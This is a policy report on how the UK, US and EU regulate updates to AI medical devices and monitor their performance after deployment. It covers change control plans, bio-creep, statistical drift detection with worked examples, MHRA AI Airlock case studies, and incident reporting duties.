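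### American, British and European rules

In October 2023 the MHRA, the FDA and Health Canada agreed five principles, which the MHRA published as *Predetermined change control plans for machine learning-enabled medical devices*. Under them, a plan should be focused and bounded, risk-based, evidence-based, transparent, and designed with the device's whole life in mind. The MHRA said the aim was to reduce the burden on developers so they could put more resources into improving their products. The principles have no legal force and contain no numerical thresholds. The workshop report describes the MHRA's guidance so far as high-level, untried in practice and incomplete on generative AI.

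The United States has done the most to put the idea into law. Congress gave PCCPs a legal basis in December 2022. The FDA issued final guidance, *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan*, in December 2024 and revised it in August 2025. Under the guidance, a plan should include a description of the planned modifications, a protocol for developing, testing and releasing them, and an assessment of their benefits and risks. The FDA reviews the plan as part of the company's application to sell the device. Once the plan is authorised, the company can make the listed changes without a new submission, provided it follows the protocol and the device's intended use stays the same.

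British law does not yet provide for PCCPs, although the MHRA supports their use. The draft Medical Devices (Amendment) Regulations would introduce them. An Approved Body would have to approve the plan, and the manufacturer would include it in the device's technical documentation before making any of the planned changes. In *MHRA Publishes Draft Amendment to the UK Medical Devices Regulations* (2026), Latham & Watkins expected Parliament to adopt the regulations in December 2026 and the new rules to take effect in June 2027.

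The draft route covers only products that an Approved Body oversees, so it excludes Class I devices and general laboratory tests, including PANProfiler. Latham & Watkins notes that software would generally remain in Class I under the draft's classification rules. Manufacturers of Class I software do not need an outside assessor's permission to update it, so they do not face the delay that a PCCP is meant to remove. However, patients whose care involves this software would gain nothing from the new checks. Unless the classification rules also change, PCCPs will make updates easier for more closely regulated devices but will not change how self-certified ones are regulated.

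The EU's device regulations have no equivalent of a PCCP. Manufacturers must report substantial changes to their notified body, the EU counterpart of an Approved Body, which decides whether to assess the device again. The EU's AI Act contains a similar idea. If a high-risk system continues to learn after sale, changes that its provider determined in advance and documented at the first assessment do not count as a "substantial modification". This part of the Act does not yet apply to medical devices, and it would not by itself remove the duty to report changes under the device regulations. The European Commission proposed simplifying those regulations in December 2025, so the position may change.

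EU rules also affect British patients, because an EU notified body, not a British one, handles significant changes to CE-marked devices above the lowest class. A company with certificates in both systems might have a British plan that permits an update its notified body has not yet considered. It would then have to wait or maintain two versions of the software.

Companies taking part in the Airlock told the MHRA that the lack of formal British provisions was a significant barrier. The MHRA's *Advancing AI Regulation in Healthcare* (2026) lists clear guidance on predetermined change control plans first among the key recommendations of the second phase. The Airlock report recommends that the guidance cover the limits of a plan, its links to surveillance, what should trigger a change, acceptance criteria, version control and rollback. It also recommends an AI-specific explanation of significant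 change.

In the government's October response to the Commission, the MHRA committed to issuing draft guidance on managing changes by December 2026, according to Patient Safety Learning. The MHRA does not appear to have published it by 5 December. The draft will be open to revision once it appears, and the statutory route will still depend on Parliament.

### How five acceptable updates can add up to a bad one

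Plans often allow a new version to be slightly worse on some measure, because test results vary by chance and an update may bring other benefits. Suppose the X-ray tool starts with a sensitivity of 92%, and its plan allows each update to be up to two percentage points worse than the previous version.

| Version | Sensitivity | Cancers missed per 1,000 | Against the previous version | Against the original |
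|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 92% | 80 | – | – |
| Update 1 | 90% | 100 | Pass | Pass |
| Update 2 | 88% | 120 | Pass | Fail |
| Update 3 | 86% | 140 | Pass | Fail |
| Update 4 | 84% | 160 | Pass | Fail |
| Update 5 | 82% | 180 | Pass | Fail |

Every update passes the test against the version before it, but the last version misses more than twice as many cancers as the first. If the allowed loss is *d* and the company makes *k* updates, the total loss can reach *k* × *d*. Comparing every update with the original limits the total loss to *d*, however many updates follow. Under that rule, the company in this example could release the first update but not the second.

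Statisticians knew of this gradual decline, which they call bio-creep, from drug trials, where a new drug may only have to be "not much worse" than an existing one. Feng, Emerson and Simon (2021), in *Approval policies for modifications to machine learning-based software as a medical device*, studied it for AI by treating the approval of updates as a long series of statistical tests. In their simulations, bio-creep occurred regularly under simple approval policies that put no limit on the overall error rate. They also designed policies that, in effect, limit mistaken approvals across the whole series. These controlled bio-creep without blocking many of the beneficial updates.

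An error budget is necessary because a bad version can pass a fixed standard by chance. A typical test might have a 5% chance of passing a version just bad enough to deserve rejection. If a company tried 20 such versions, each on fresh cases, the chance that at least one would pass would be 1 − 0.95²⁰, or 64%. A plan should limit the number of attempts or make the test stricter as they accumulate. It should also require the company to report the versions that failed.

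Testing a narrow margin takes many patients. If a new version's true sensitivity is 92%, the company would need about 1,300 patients with cancer to have an 80% chance of showing that it is better than 90%, with the same 5% error rate. At 60 cancers a month, the hospitals in the example would take nearly two years to supply them. Using a large archive of past X-rays would be much faster, but the company would learn a little about the images each time it used them, and could end up with a model that did well on the archive and worse elsewhere. Having an independent body hold the images and return only a pass or a fail would reduce this problem.

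Feng and colleagues' policies assume that patients and data sources stay the same, but in practice these often change. After the hospitals replace their scanners, a model could still find 92% of cancers in the original images but far fewer in new ones. The company should therefore test each update on both old and recent images, though the standard can stay the same.

A fixed standard also allows a device that has improved to get worse again. If one update raised sensitivity to 96%, the original standard would allow the next to fall back to 90%. Requiring each version to match the best so far would prevent that, but a version that scored 96% by luck would then block sound updates. A reasonable compromise is to raise the standard only after the better performance has held up in use.

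US law guards against a related decline, from one product to the next. Many devices reach the American market because the FDA finds them substantially equivalent to an existing device. A company must make that comparison with the version the FDA cleared or approved, not one later changed under a PCCP.

### Eye2Gene and the shortage of patients

Eye2Gene, still a research tool, analyses retinal scans together with genetic data to help identify people with inherited retinal diseases. Scientists keep finding new links between genes and these diseases, so its developers will want to add genes over time. They used the Airlock to explore whether a PCCP could cover such additions and how to monitor a device when few patients have each disease.

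The usual thresholds work badly here. Suppose the developers add a gene and find ten patients with a confirmed diagnosis, nine of whom the tool identifies correctly. The observed rate is 90%, but the 95% confidence interval runs from about 55% to almost 100%. If an update identified eight of the ten, it might be worse, or the difference might be due to chance. Genetic tests can also be slow and are often inconclusive, so the correct diagnosis may be uncertain.

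A fixed set of test cases also becomes less useful. If the original set covers 60 genes and the tool later covers 90, good results on the set don't show how well the tool handles the other 30. Workshop participants agreed that the set might have to grow with the product, but recognised that changing it could alter the reference point the regulator had agreed to. The developers could keep the original cases unchanged, add a separate set for the new genes and report the two results side by side, so that any drop in performance on the first 60 genes would remain visible.

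Participants did not settle whether adding a gene changes the intended use. They agreed that an addition would need reassessment if the approved plan had not specified it or if the pre-market evidence was too weak. They also discussed letting a manufacturer amend its plan later, with the Approved Body's approval. For rare diseases this seems more realistic than listing every possible gene at the start, and reviewing one new gene should be a much smaller task than reviewing the whole device. The evidence required would have to reflect how few patients exist, and perhaps clinicians should be clearly warned about genes on which the tool has had little testing.

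### Continuous learning and new patient groups

A PCCP assumes that a manufacturer finishes and tests a version before releasing it, but a model that adjusts itself after every patient has no finished version to test. Participants worried that continuous training might amount to constant significant changes. They also thought that a PCCP should not cover changes that the manufacturer cannot adequately monitor.

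The simplest solution is to let the model learn in the background while a locked copy is used for patient care. The company could test the learning copy every few months and release it if it passed. Waiting months between updates loses little, because many outcomes are slow to appear. A missed lung cancer may take a year to be discovered, so a model that changed daily would go through hundreds of versions before anyone could judge the first. The FDA's guidance allows plans for automatic updates, which may suit devices that get quick and reliable feedback, such as one that predicts a blood test result due an hour later.

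Participants generally agreed that extending a device's use from adults to children would need reassessment, but disagreed about patient groups that a broad intended purpose already covers. If the intended purpose says "all patients", a manufacturer can claim that a group is not new even though it has barely tested the device on that group. Approved Bodies could prevent this by asking manufacturers to state the tested population in the plan, separately from the intended purpose.

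The rule should not stop companies from correcting poor performance in a group that already uses the device. DeepX Health wanted to know whether it could retrain its skin lesion software under a PCCP if surveillance showed worse results for darker skin. Participants supported this in principle, within set performance limits. But the company may need about ten times as much data as the UK can supply. It could use foreign images, taken with different cameras in different health systems, or synthetic images, which can amplify existing bias. Either could be acceptable for training if the final test used real UK patients. The test would also have to cover lighter skin, since retraining to improve results for one group can worsen them for another.

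### When a supplier replaces the language model

Many devices depend on a language model that another company owns and updates. Most workshop participants thought switching to a different version of such a model would usually fall outside a PCCP. The Safe Summarisation team, however, included model changes in its plan. It rated each change as major or minor according to whether the new model came from the same family and reasoned similarly.

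A model's family name is a weak guide to risk, because two models from one supplier can behave quite differently, as TORTUS AI found when it compared GPT-4 and GPT-5. Language models are also harder to test than image classifiers, because they can give different answers to the same input. Engineers have to run each case several times and measure how often serious errors occur, including omissions and misplaced emphasis, instead of just checking that the new version reproduces the old one's output.

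A PCCP binds the manufacturer but not the supplier of its model. The supplier could change the model without notice, before the manufacturer can carry out the agreed tests, or withdraw the old version, so that the manufacturer cannot roll back to it. A manufacturer whose plan covers model changes therefore needs a contract with the supplier that fixes the model version, requires notice of changes and keeps the old version available for some time after the switch. A manufacturer that cannot get those terms could run a model on its own computers, where nobody else can change it.

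### Small changes that add up to a new purpose

A device's purpose can also change in small steps. Numan, a weight-loss treatment company, brought the Airlock a conversational assistant that it presented as wellness support. Workshop participants were comfortable with general advice on diet and exercise, but their view shifted once the product combined clinician-reviewed blood results, long-term memory of the user and advice tailored to a condition. Each feature was low-risk, but together they made the assistant look like a medical device.

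Participants in the workshop on change plans strongly agreed that regulators need to consider cumulative change explicitly. They could not say when a series of updates should trigger reassessment, or when a product becomes a new one. They suggested that a plan should track successive updates against set measures and define when their total effect requires a new review.

A device's purpose can also be compared with the original, but it can't be measured with a single number like sensitivity. A company could keep a record of what the device did when the Approved Body first certified it, including who used it, what it showed them and which decisions they made. Every year, or after a set number of updates, someone outside the product team could compare the current device with that record. For the X-ray tool, the reviewer might find that the software now hides its least urgent images until the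 next day and that radiologists have stopped opening them in the evening. In practice, the tool would have started clearing normal X-rays, although no single update had given it permission to do so.

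## Detecting a fall in performance during use

A change plan covers updates that a manufacturer chooses to make. Performance can also fall even if the software has not changed, for instance when a hospital buys new scanners. Someone then has to detect the fall from data collected during use, which for many devices takes longer than one might expect.

### What the Commission recommends

Robinson (2026), in *MHRA Sets Out 44 AI Recommendations for UK Healthcare*, quotes two of the Commission's recommendations on monitoring. The MHRA should continue to tailor post-market surveillance to a device's risks, its benefits and the uncertainty about them. It should also introduce ways to identify AI devices in use, including "appropriate version control". According to HTN, the Commission also wants more regular performance reports and a process for manufacturers to report degradation and emerging risks.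 The government has accepted these recommendations.

It is useful to consider uncertainty when deciding how closely to monitor a device. If two devices do the same job and carry the same risk, but one has a record from 60 hospitals and the other from three, the second needs closer monitoring until its record grows. This gives its manufacturer a reason to collect good evidence, because a better record should bring lighter reporting. A major update, or a move into a new kind of hospital, would raise the uncertainty again.

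Current surveillance rules require manufacturers to monitor their devices, but they do not fully suit AI. In its report on the second phase of the AI Airlock, the MHRA found that the rules assume changes in performance are discrete and detectable, and that an identifiable incident usually triggers regulatory action. A device that misses slightly more cancers each month may never cause a recognisable incident. The MHRA also found that it was unclear what manufacturers should monitor, how often, and which signals matter.

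### Four kinds of evidence

| Evidence | Examples | When it arrives | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inputs | Scanner type, image brightness, patients' ages | At once | Cases where the same inputs now mean something different |
| Outputs | Share of scans flagged | At once | Missed cases of an uncommon disease |
| Clinicians' responses | Overrides, edits, time spent checking | Within minutes or days | Errors that clinicians overlook too |
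| Confirmed outcomes | Biopsies, later diagnoses | After weeks, months or years | Patients whom nobody followed up |

The quickest evidence of a fall in performance is a change in the number of scans a device flags, but this is also the least direct evidence. For example, a device that flags possible cancers might be used at a clinic doing 200 scans a week, where 1% of patients have cancer. With a sensitivity of 90% and a specificity of 95%, it would flag about 11.7 scans a week. If its sensitivity fell to 60%, it would flag 11.1. The device would miss four times as many cancers, but staff monitoring the number of flags would see almost no difference, because most flags were already false alarms.

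Clinicians' responses are also hard to interpret because doctors may override a device less often either when it has improved or when they have stopped checking it carefully. Experts at the MHRA's workshop on surveillance and change plans thought shorter review times and less feedback could be useful signs of declining attention, but cautioned that many other things also affect clinicians' behaviour.

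### Outcomes that arrive late or never

Only confirmed outcomes show directly whether the device was right, and they are often incomplete in a way that makes it look more accurate than it is. If the device flags a scan, the patient will usually have further tests, which confirm or rule out cancer within weeks. If it misses a cancer, the patient may go home, and the hospital may learn of the cancer a year later or not at all.

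Suppose 100 patients have cancer and the device finds 90 of them. If only three of the ten missed cancers are known by the time of the review, its sensitivity appears to be 90 out of 93, or 97%. If its true sensitivity then falls to 80%, it finds 80 cancers and misses 20. If six of those 20 are known by the review, its sensitivity appears to be 80 out of 86, or 93%, so a fall of ten percentage points appears to be a fall of about four.

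The delay also distorts comparisons over time. Last month's confirmed successes are already in the records but most of its misses are not, so recent months look better than they were. Analysts can avoid this by comparing groups of patients with equal follow-up, such as those scanned in two different Januaries, with 12 months of records for each group.

A hospital that cannot wait for follow-up could ask radiologists to reread a random sample of unflagged scans. At the clinic in the example, only about one unflagged scan in 940 contains a missed cancer, so at two minutes a scan, a radiologist would spend about 31 hours to find one. Radiologists would find missed cancers faster if the sample included more scans that the device scored just below its threshold, but analysts would then have to correct for the uneven sampling.

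For some diseases, even a full investigation gives no firm answer. In the MHRA's *Phase 2 Candidate Case Studies*, Eye2Gene's developers report that genetic testing is inconclusive in over 40% of the rare eye disease cases the tool is meant to help with. In those cases, nobody can confirm that the tool's gene predictions have become worse.

The human answer used for comparison may also be wrong. At the Airlock workshop on Octopath, the pathology software described earlier, its developers reported that it found 32% more dividing cells than pathologists did. A molecular stain supported a high proportion of the extra detections. If a hospital treated the pathologists' count as the truth, it would record many of those correct detections as errors.

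### How many cases it takes

Even with perfect follow-up, a small clinic sees too few patients with the disease to notice a modest fall. Suppose the device's sensitivity should be 90%, and the clinic wants to detect a fall to 85%. It accepts a 5% chance of a false alarm if nothing has changed and wants an 80% chance of detecting the fall if it is real. The number of confirmed positive cases it needs is approximately:

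n = [1.645 × √(p₀(1 − p₀)) + 0.842 × √(p₁(1 − p₁))]² ÷ (p₀ − p₁)²

Here p₀ is 0.90 and p₁ is 0.85. The figures 1.645 and 0.842 are the normal distribution values for the 5% and the 80%. The answer is about 250 cases. At 1% prevalence, the clinic would have to scan about 25,000 patients to find them.

| | One clinic | 30 clinics together |
|---|---|---|
| Scans a week | 200 | 6,000 |
| Patients with cancer a week | 2 | 60 |
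| Time to reach 250 cases | About 2 years 5 months | About 4 weeks |

Pooling data from 30 similar clinics makes it feasible to detect a fall in performance, but the four weeks cover only the scanning. If missed cancers take up to a year to be discovered, the result will not be known for about 13 months, unless radiologists reread some of the scans.

Pooling can also hide a serious local failure. If sensitivity falls to 60% at one of the 30 clinics and stays at 90% at the other 29, the average is still 89%. Detecting a fall from 90% to 89% would take about 5,700 cases, or nearly two years of data from all 30 clinics. During that time the failing clinic would miss about 75 cancers, instead of the 19 or so expected at 90%.

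The clinic could detect the problem much sooner from its own data, because the fall is so large. For example, it could raise an alarm if the device missed four or more of 13 consecutive cancers. At two cancers a week, 13 cancers would take between six and seven weeks to appear. This rule would have an 83% chance of catching a fall in sensitivity to 60%, and a 3% chance of raising a false alarm if nothing was wrong.

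Applied to all 30 clinics, though, the same rule has a 65% chance of producing at least one false alarm in each round of 13 cases. Raising the threshold to eight misses in 24 cases would cut that chance to 5% and still detect the failing clinic about 80% of the time, but it would take 12 weeks. A monitoring programme therefore needs to examine both the pooled figure and each clinic's own figure, and adjust for the number of comparisons.

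### Why each version needs a label

The same arithmetic explains the recommendation on version control. Suppose ten of the 30 clinics install an update that lowers sensitivity to 84%, while the other 20 keep the old version. The pooled figure falls to 88%, and detecting the fall takes about 1,470 cases, or 25 weeks. If every result carries a version number, analysts can look at the ten updated clinics alone. They then need about 180 cases, which those clinics supply in nine weeks, and they know where to look for the cause.

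A version number from the manufacturer may not be enough, because hospitals can adjust a device locally and a supplier can replace the language model it uses. A useful record would therefore include the local settings, any third-party model and the date of each change. The MHRA could also use such records to find every hospital running a faulty version, which would be urgent if the fault were dangerous.

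No such system exists yet for AI devices in general. According to *UK Regulator MHRA Takes AI and MedTech Agenda to AdvaMed 2026* (2026), the MHRA's strategy to 2030 includes plans to improve device data and traceability and to set up a centre for AI and digital health.

### A running control chart

The tests so far collect a fixed number of cases and then give one verdict. In practice a monitoring team wants to look at the results as they come in, and repeating a test with a 5% error rate every week would soon produce a false alarm. Engineers in manufacturing solved this problem decades ago with the cumulative sum chart, or CUSUM, which keeps a running score:

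Sₜ = max(0, Sₜ₋₁ + wₜ)

Sₜ is the score after confirmed case number t, and wₜ is the number of points that case adds or removes. The points depend on how much more likely each result is at the lower sensitivity than at the normal one. A missed cancer changes the score by ln(0.15 ÷ 0.10), or 0.405, and a cancer the device finds changes it by ln(0.85 ÷ 0.90), or −0.057. Dividing both values by 0.057 lets staff keep the score by hand, adding about 7 points for each miss and subtracting 1 for each cancer found. The score never drops below zero, because a long run of good results could otherwise delay a later alarm.

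The score rises by 7 for each cancer the device misses and falls by 1 for each it finds, but never goes below zero. If the device finds two cancers, misses one, finds three more and then misses two, the score goes 0, 0, 7, 6, 5, 4, 11, 18. When the score is above zero, it falls on average by 0.2 points per cancer at a sensitivity of 90% and rises by the same amount at 85%. The team sets a threshold in advance and investigates when the score reaches it.

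| Alarm threshold | Cases between false alarms | Cases to detect a fall to 85% | Cases to detect a fall to 60% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 350 | 87 | 14 |
| 50 | 1,670 | 176 | 23 |
| 70 | 6,370 | 273 | 32 |

These figures are averages and assume the score starts at zero. For the 30 clinics together, which have 60 cancers a week, a threshold of 30 would cause a false alarm about every six weeks. A threshold of 50 would cause one about every 28 weeks, but the team would take about 90 cases longer to notice a real fall to 85%, and the device would miss four or five more cancers in that time. The better choice depends on what the hospitals do after an alarm. If they first recheck 50 images, six false alarms in nine months may be tolerable. If they have to switch the device off, they will want stronger evidence.

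Each clinic could also keep its own chart. With a threshold of 50, a clinic seeing two cancers a week would have a false alarm about once in 16 years and would detect a fall in sensitivity to 60% in about 12 weeks. It would take well over a year to detect a fall to 85%, so the pooled chart is better suited to that. The pooled chart would be of little use for detecting the single failing clinic, because average sensitivity would be 89%, and at that level the pooled score would still tend to fall.

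### Changes that are real but unimportant

A statistically significant change need not matter to patients, a distinction that the MHRA found in all three areas of the Airlock's second phase.

Nearly all patients at the 30 clinics are healthy, so the clinics gather data on false alarms very quickly. In about two weeks they could detect a fall in specificity from 95% to 94.5%. The fall would be real, but it would add only one wrongly flagged patient a week at each clinic, which staff might not notice. But a clinic where the device had missed two of the last four cancers would not yet have statistically convincing evidence of a fall in sensitivity, although the problem could be serious.

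Eye2Gene's developers noted that a new retinal scanner can change the statistical properties of the images without affecting the accuracy of the diagnosis. They also showed how hard it is to set a clinical limit. Their screening model was 93% accurate on an independent set of test images. For the Airlock exercise, they proposed an acceptable range of 70% to 98%, with the upper limit as a check for overfitting. The model's errors could therefore rise from 7 to 30 in every 100 answers before its accuracy fell below the range. Workshop participants thought the wider plan needed much more detail, particularly on how the developers would make decisions.

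Participants in the Octopath workshop thought week-to-week variation in performance could be a useful measure alongside the average. But some variation is inevitable in small samples. If a device had a constant sensitivity of 91% and a hospital confirmed 50 cases a week, chance alone would produce weekly figures between about 83% and 99%. A manufacturer would have to show that the variation exceeded this range before treating it as a fault.

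### Whether changes in the inputs give enough warning

Confirmed outcomes are slow to arrive, so manufacturers have a strong reason to monitor inputs instead, which can be very fast. In the earlier example, a skin cancer model detects 90% of cancers in most patients and 70% in a group with few training images. If that group grows from 5% to 10% of patients, staff could detect the change from the records of about 150 patients. Overall sensitivity would fall only from 89% to 88%, and confirming that directly would take about 6,200 patients with cancer.

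But the input data alone would not show that the change was harmful. If the model worked equally well in both groups, the same alarm would go off even though sensitivity had not fallen. The manufacturer has to know already, from confirmed outcomes, how the model performs in each group.

Input monitoring can also miss a real fall in performance. In a concept shift, the same inputs come to imply a different risk, so a hospital that monitored only inputs would see nothing unusual, however many patients it had.

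The Airlock's second phase did not establish how well input monitoring works in practice. Eye2Gene's scenarios involving new scanners and different patients were workshop discussions, so nobody measured how many real falls in performance an alarm would have caught. NHS England recommended monitoring inputs after its measures of a summarising tool's output did not detect a deliberate change, but it did not test input monitoring. For now, an input alarm is best treated as a reason to check a sample of cases, and the absence of an alarm as weak evidence that a device is working well.

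A hospital can check performance more reliably when it suspects that equipment is the cause. Octopath's developers drafted a protocol for hospitals to verify the software on their own scanners. A laboratory might keep 100 slides with known answers and scan them again whenever it changes a scanner or a stain. It would get a result within a day or so because it would not have to wait for new diagnoses. The slides would not reveal a change in the patients, so the hospital would still need the slower forms of monitoring.

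### Monitoring generated text

A good summary of a hospital stay can take many forms, so nobody can count right and wrong answers as they can for a scan. NHS England worked on this problem with a tool called Safe Summarisation, and also tested the tool's change plan in the Airlock. The tool runs on the NHS Federated Data Platform, which brings together data from hospitals' separate computer systems. It extracts quotations from a patient's notes and uses them to write a summary in four sections. A clinician can accept, edit or replace each section.

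In the MHRA case study, the team measured the quality of summaries in two ways. A second language model scored each summary on qualities such as completeness, readability and how well the notes supported it. The team also worked with clinicians to produce 49 questions that a good summary should answer. A language model answered each question twice, first from the notes and then from the summary, and software compared the meaning of the two answers. If the notes contained an answer and the summary did not, the score was zero. The second method is good at finding omissions, but only of facts covered by the questions.

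To see how stable the scores were, the team put the same notes through the whole process 500 times without changing the software. The score for support in the notes stayed at its maximum every time, but the scores for completeness varied widely. Such variation could easily hide a real loss of content. The team concluded that this way of measuring completeness was probably inadequate and turned to the question method instead.

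The team then replaced the underlying model, Claude Sonnet 3.7, with the newer Claude Sonnet 4.6. The judge rated the new summaries more complete and more concise but less readable, with information packed tightly. The team had expected no measure to get worse. Its monitoring detected the change, but a person still had to decide whether fuller, denser summaries were better for a doctor at the end of a shift.

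In the most revealing experiment, the team simulated drift by introducing a made-up disease into the last two of four weeks of synthetic notes. None of its measures detected the change, and the team offered two explanations. The surrounding text may have given the model enough information to summarise the notes properly, in which case there was no fall in performance to detect. Or both the model and its judge may have lacked information about the disease, so the judge could not recognise a poor summary. The second possibility would be dangerous, and automatic scores alone cannot distinguish it from the first, so clinicians would have to read the summaries.

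The team eventually produced a visible fall in completeness scores by deleting symptoms and other context from the new patients' notes. The scores recovered once the team gave the model reference information about the disease. The team acknowledged that the example was forced, because the notes contained less information. It showed that an alarm could lead to a correction, but not that the system would detect a subtler problem.

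Clinicians' edits offered another signal. An associated project recorded how much users changed each summary before accepting it, and found that edits increased after a model change that users disliked. A fall in edits was harder to explain, since it could mean better summaries or tired clinicians. The team thought longer studies in real use would be needed to tell which.

NHS England concluded that input monitoring and fast feedback from users would detect drift better than a language model acting as judge. All its tests used synthetic notes, and none involved clinicians working under pressure. According to EMJ's *Health + AI Tech Show* (2026), NHS England has introduced an AI tool for discharge summaries, hosted on the same platform, at two London trusts, so real data may now be easier to obtain.

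Independent review of a random sample would be the most direct check on tools like these. To detect a rise in serious errors from 2% to 4% of summaries, with the same statistical error rates as before, clinicians would have to compare about 390 summaries with the original notes. At ten minutes each, this would take 65 hours. Hospitals using a national tool could manage this by sharing the work, but it would be a heavy burden for one hospital monitoring a product by itself.

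### Who should do the work

Manufacturers must by law carry out post-market surveillance, and participants in the Octopath workshop agreed that manufacturers should define the measures, the triggers and the response. Manufacturers know their products best and can compare results from many hospitals. But they have a commercial interest in finding that their product was right, and hospitals hold the later diagnoses that show whether it was. A single hospital can look up its own patients' outcomes, but it may see only two relevant cases a week.

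An outside service could bring the two together. The MHRA's *Exploring AI in healthcare* (2025) describes one that the company Newton's Tree tested in the Airlock's pilot phase. Its Federated AI Monitoring Service is designed to monitor other manufacturers' devices and identify safety problems in real time. A hospital with 20 AI devices could then use one monitoring system instead of 20 separate dashboards. That would suit the clinicians in the Octopath workshop, who preferred a few trusted measures they could act on to a long list of accuracy figures. The service would still need confirmed outcomes and funding.

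Monitoring could also be built into the product. The National AI Commission's *Summary Minutes Sixth Meeting of National Commission* (2026) record that members saw a need to consider how to build surveillance functions into AI systems and include surveillance in change plans. Built-in monitoring would make it easy to record inputs, outputs and versions, but it would not supply outcomes recorded elsewhere, such as the results of a biopsy at another hospital.

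Access to data is therefore likely to be a bigger obstacle than software. At an earlier meeting, the National AI Commission discussed better access to patient and safety data, and whether healthcare providers can carry out monitoring. Members considered using test beds to try new approaches. Staff have privacy interests as well. NHS England found that measuring edits could involve identifiable data about individual clinicians, and that their written comments might also identify people, but it did not have time to resolve this. If clinicians suspected that managers were using the figures to judge them, they might make a few needless edits to look diligent, which would make the figures unreliable.

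It is probably most practical for hospitals to supply outcomes, a body independent of the manufacturers to pool them by clinic and version, and manufacturers to investigate the alarms. Monitoring every product equally thoroughly would be wasteful. A device that clears scans without a radiologist might justify continuous charts and regular second readings, while an occasional audit could be enough for a tool that drafts letters. This is one way to apply the Commission's principle of proportionate surveillance.

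More frequent reports will also create work for the regulator. The MHRA's Airlock report recommended that the agency ensure it has enough capacity for any additional surveillance. Otherwise, a manufacturer's report of a fall in performance could go unread for months, even if it was submitted on time.

### The third phase of the AI Airlock

The MHRA plans to work on these problems in the Airlock's third phase. The MHRA's *Government backs recommendations of NHS doctors-led AI Commission* (2026) states that developers, regulators and healthcare organisations will test ways to monitor real products after deployment. The agency planned to choose the first participants in November 2026.

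Device manufacturers, academics and developers of related products can all apply for the phase, according to the MHRA's *AI Airlock* page, so a company that sells monitoring software could take part without a medical device of its own. On 23 November the MHRA and NICE also opened a separate Airlock for AI in mental health, where outcomes are often harder to confirm than a cancer diagnosis.

The third phase also has more time. Participants in the second phase had about six months, and the Airlock's technical experts told its independent evaluators that 6 to 12 months would be more suitable. Even 12 months would be short for a study of missed cancers, but the Department of Health and Social Care has funded the programme for three years from April 2026. That would be long enough to record input changes, clinicians' overrides and automatic scores, then compare them with confirmed outcomes. The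 comparison would show which of these quick signals predict a fall in performance and how often they raise false alarms.

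## Reporting faults and harm, and who answers for them

Statistical monitoring needs many cases to detect a fall in performance. A sudden fault, or an injury to one patient, is usually discovered because someone reports it. The law in Great Britain sets strict deadlines for manufacturers to report, but the MHRA depends largely on voluntary reports from hospitals and clinicians.

### Who must report what today

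Under post-market surveillance rules in force since 16 June 2025, a manufacturer must tell the MHRA about every serious incident involving its device in Great Britain. An incident is serious if it led, or could have led, to a death, a serious deterioration in someone's health or a serious threat to public health. The manufacturer has two days to report a public health threat, 10 days for a death or an unexpected serious deterioration, and 15 days for any other serious incident. It must also investigate the cause, notify the MHRA of safety corrections such as an urgent software fix, and report any statistically significant rise in less serious incidents. The same rules cover CE-marked devices, so better reporting could improve oversight of the many products that would never use a staged route.

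The deadlines run from the day the manufacturer learns of the incident. Suppose a hospital discovers on 1 March that a patient died after its chest X-ray software put an urgent image at the back of the queue. If the hospital tells the manufacturer 19 days later, on 20 March, the manufacturer still has until 30 March to report the death.

Hospitals have reporting duties too, but most of their reports go to other bodies. The position in England is roughly as follows:

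| Who reports | What | To whom | How binding |
|---|---|---|---|
| Manufacturer | Serious incidents | MHRA | Legal duty with deadlines |
| Hospital | Deaths and serious injuries linked to care | Care Quality Commission, which inspects providers (NHS trusts can use the NHS system) | Legal duty |
| NHS hospital | Other safety incidents, including near misses | NHS England's Learn from Patient Safety Events service | NHS contracts and policy |
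| Doctor | Device incidents that put patients at risk | MHRA, by Yellow Card | Professional duty |
| Patient | Any suspected problem with a device | MHRA, by Yellow Card | Voluntary |

The MHRA only "strongly encourages" GPs to report, according to Pulse's *MHRA asks GPs to report all AI inaccuracies to Yellow Card scheme*. But the General Medical Council, which licenses doctors, requires them in its professional standards to report device incidents that put patients at risk. A doctor who doesn't commits no offence but could face criticism in a disciplinary case. Hospitals have no general legal duty to report incidents to the MHRA. NHS staff who record a device problem in the NHS system are also expected to send a Yellow Card, so they may fill in two forms for the same event.

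These rules do not cover tools that fall outside device law, such as those intended only to transcribe consultations. Their makers have no duty to report errors to the MHRA, even if a mistake in a transcript leads a doctor to prescribe the wrong dose.

### Malfunction, incident, near miss and harm

A device malfunctions when it does not work as its manufacturer specified. "Incident" is broader. The MHRA's Yellow Card guidance, as quoted by Pulse, uses it for any event that injured or almost injured someone, or affected their treatment or diagnosis. A near miss is an incident that could have hurt a patient but did not, through luck or because someone stepped in. Harm is the injury itself, including a disease getting worse because of a late diagnosis.

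AI devices produce many events that fit these definitions awkwardly.

| Event | Is it a malfunction? | Could a clinician send a Yellow Card? | Must the manufacturer report it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Software working within its stated error rate misses a cancer | No | Yes | Probably not, unless misses exceed the stated rate |
| A doctor corrects a wrong summary | Depends on the specification | Yes | Only if the error could have caused serious harm |
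| A device works less well for one ethnic group | Depends on what the manufacturer promised for that group | Yes, but few clinicians would see the pattern | Unclear |

The chest X-ray software described earlier finds 92% of lung cancers. At hospitals that see 60 patients with lung cancer a month, it will miss about five of them while working as specified. A patient whose cancer it misses may be no better off than if the software had broken down. The MHRA lists false negative results among its examples of reportable problems, so a radiologist can send a Yellow Card about any of the five. The manufacturer could argue that it has nothing to report, because a miss within the stated rate is neither a malfunction nor a deterioration. That is reasonable for a single case, but someone still has to check that the misses stay within the stated rate, and the manufacturer cannot do that unless hospitals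 report them to it.

The MHRA has asked GPs to report even suspected inaccuracies in AI summaries. Dylan Summers, a GP, objected in a comment on the Pulse article that doctors would not report an error they noticed on rereading a handwritten first draft, and asked why an AI draft should be different. One answer is that software can repeat the same error in thousands of practices, whereas a doctor's slip affects one record. But reporting every error, even if corrected, would be impractical. A practice with ten clinicians who each see 25 patients a day produces 1,250 notes a week. If one in five contained doubtful material, as in TORTUS AI's tests with both safeguards on, the practice would have 250 reports to make each week, which would take about 21 hours at five minutes each. It would be more sensible for the software to count corrections automatically, and for clinicians to report only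 errors that could have changed a patient's treatment.

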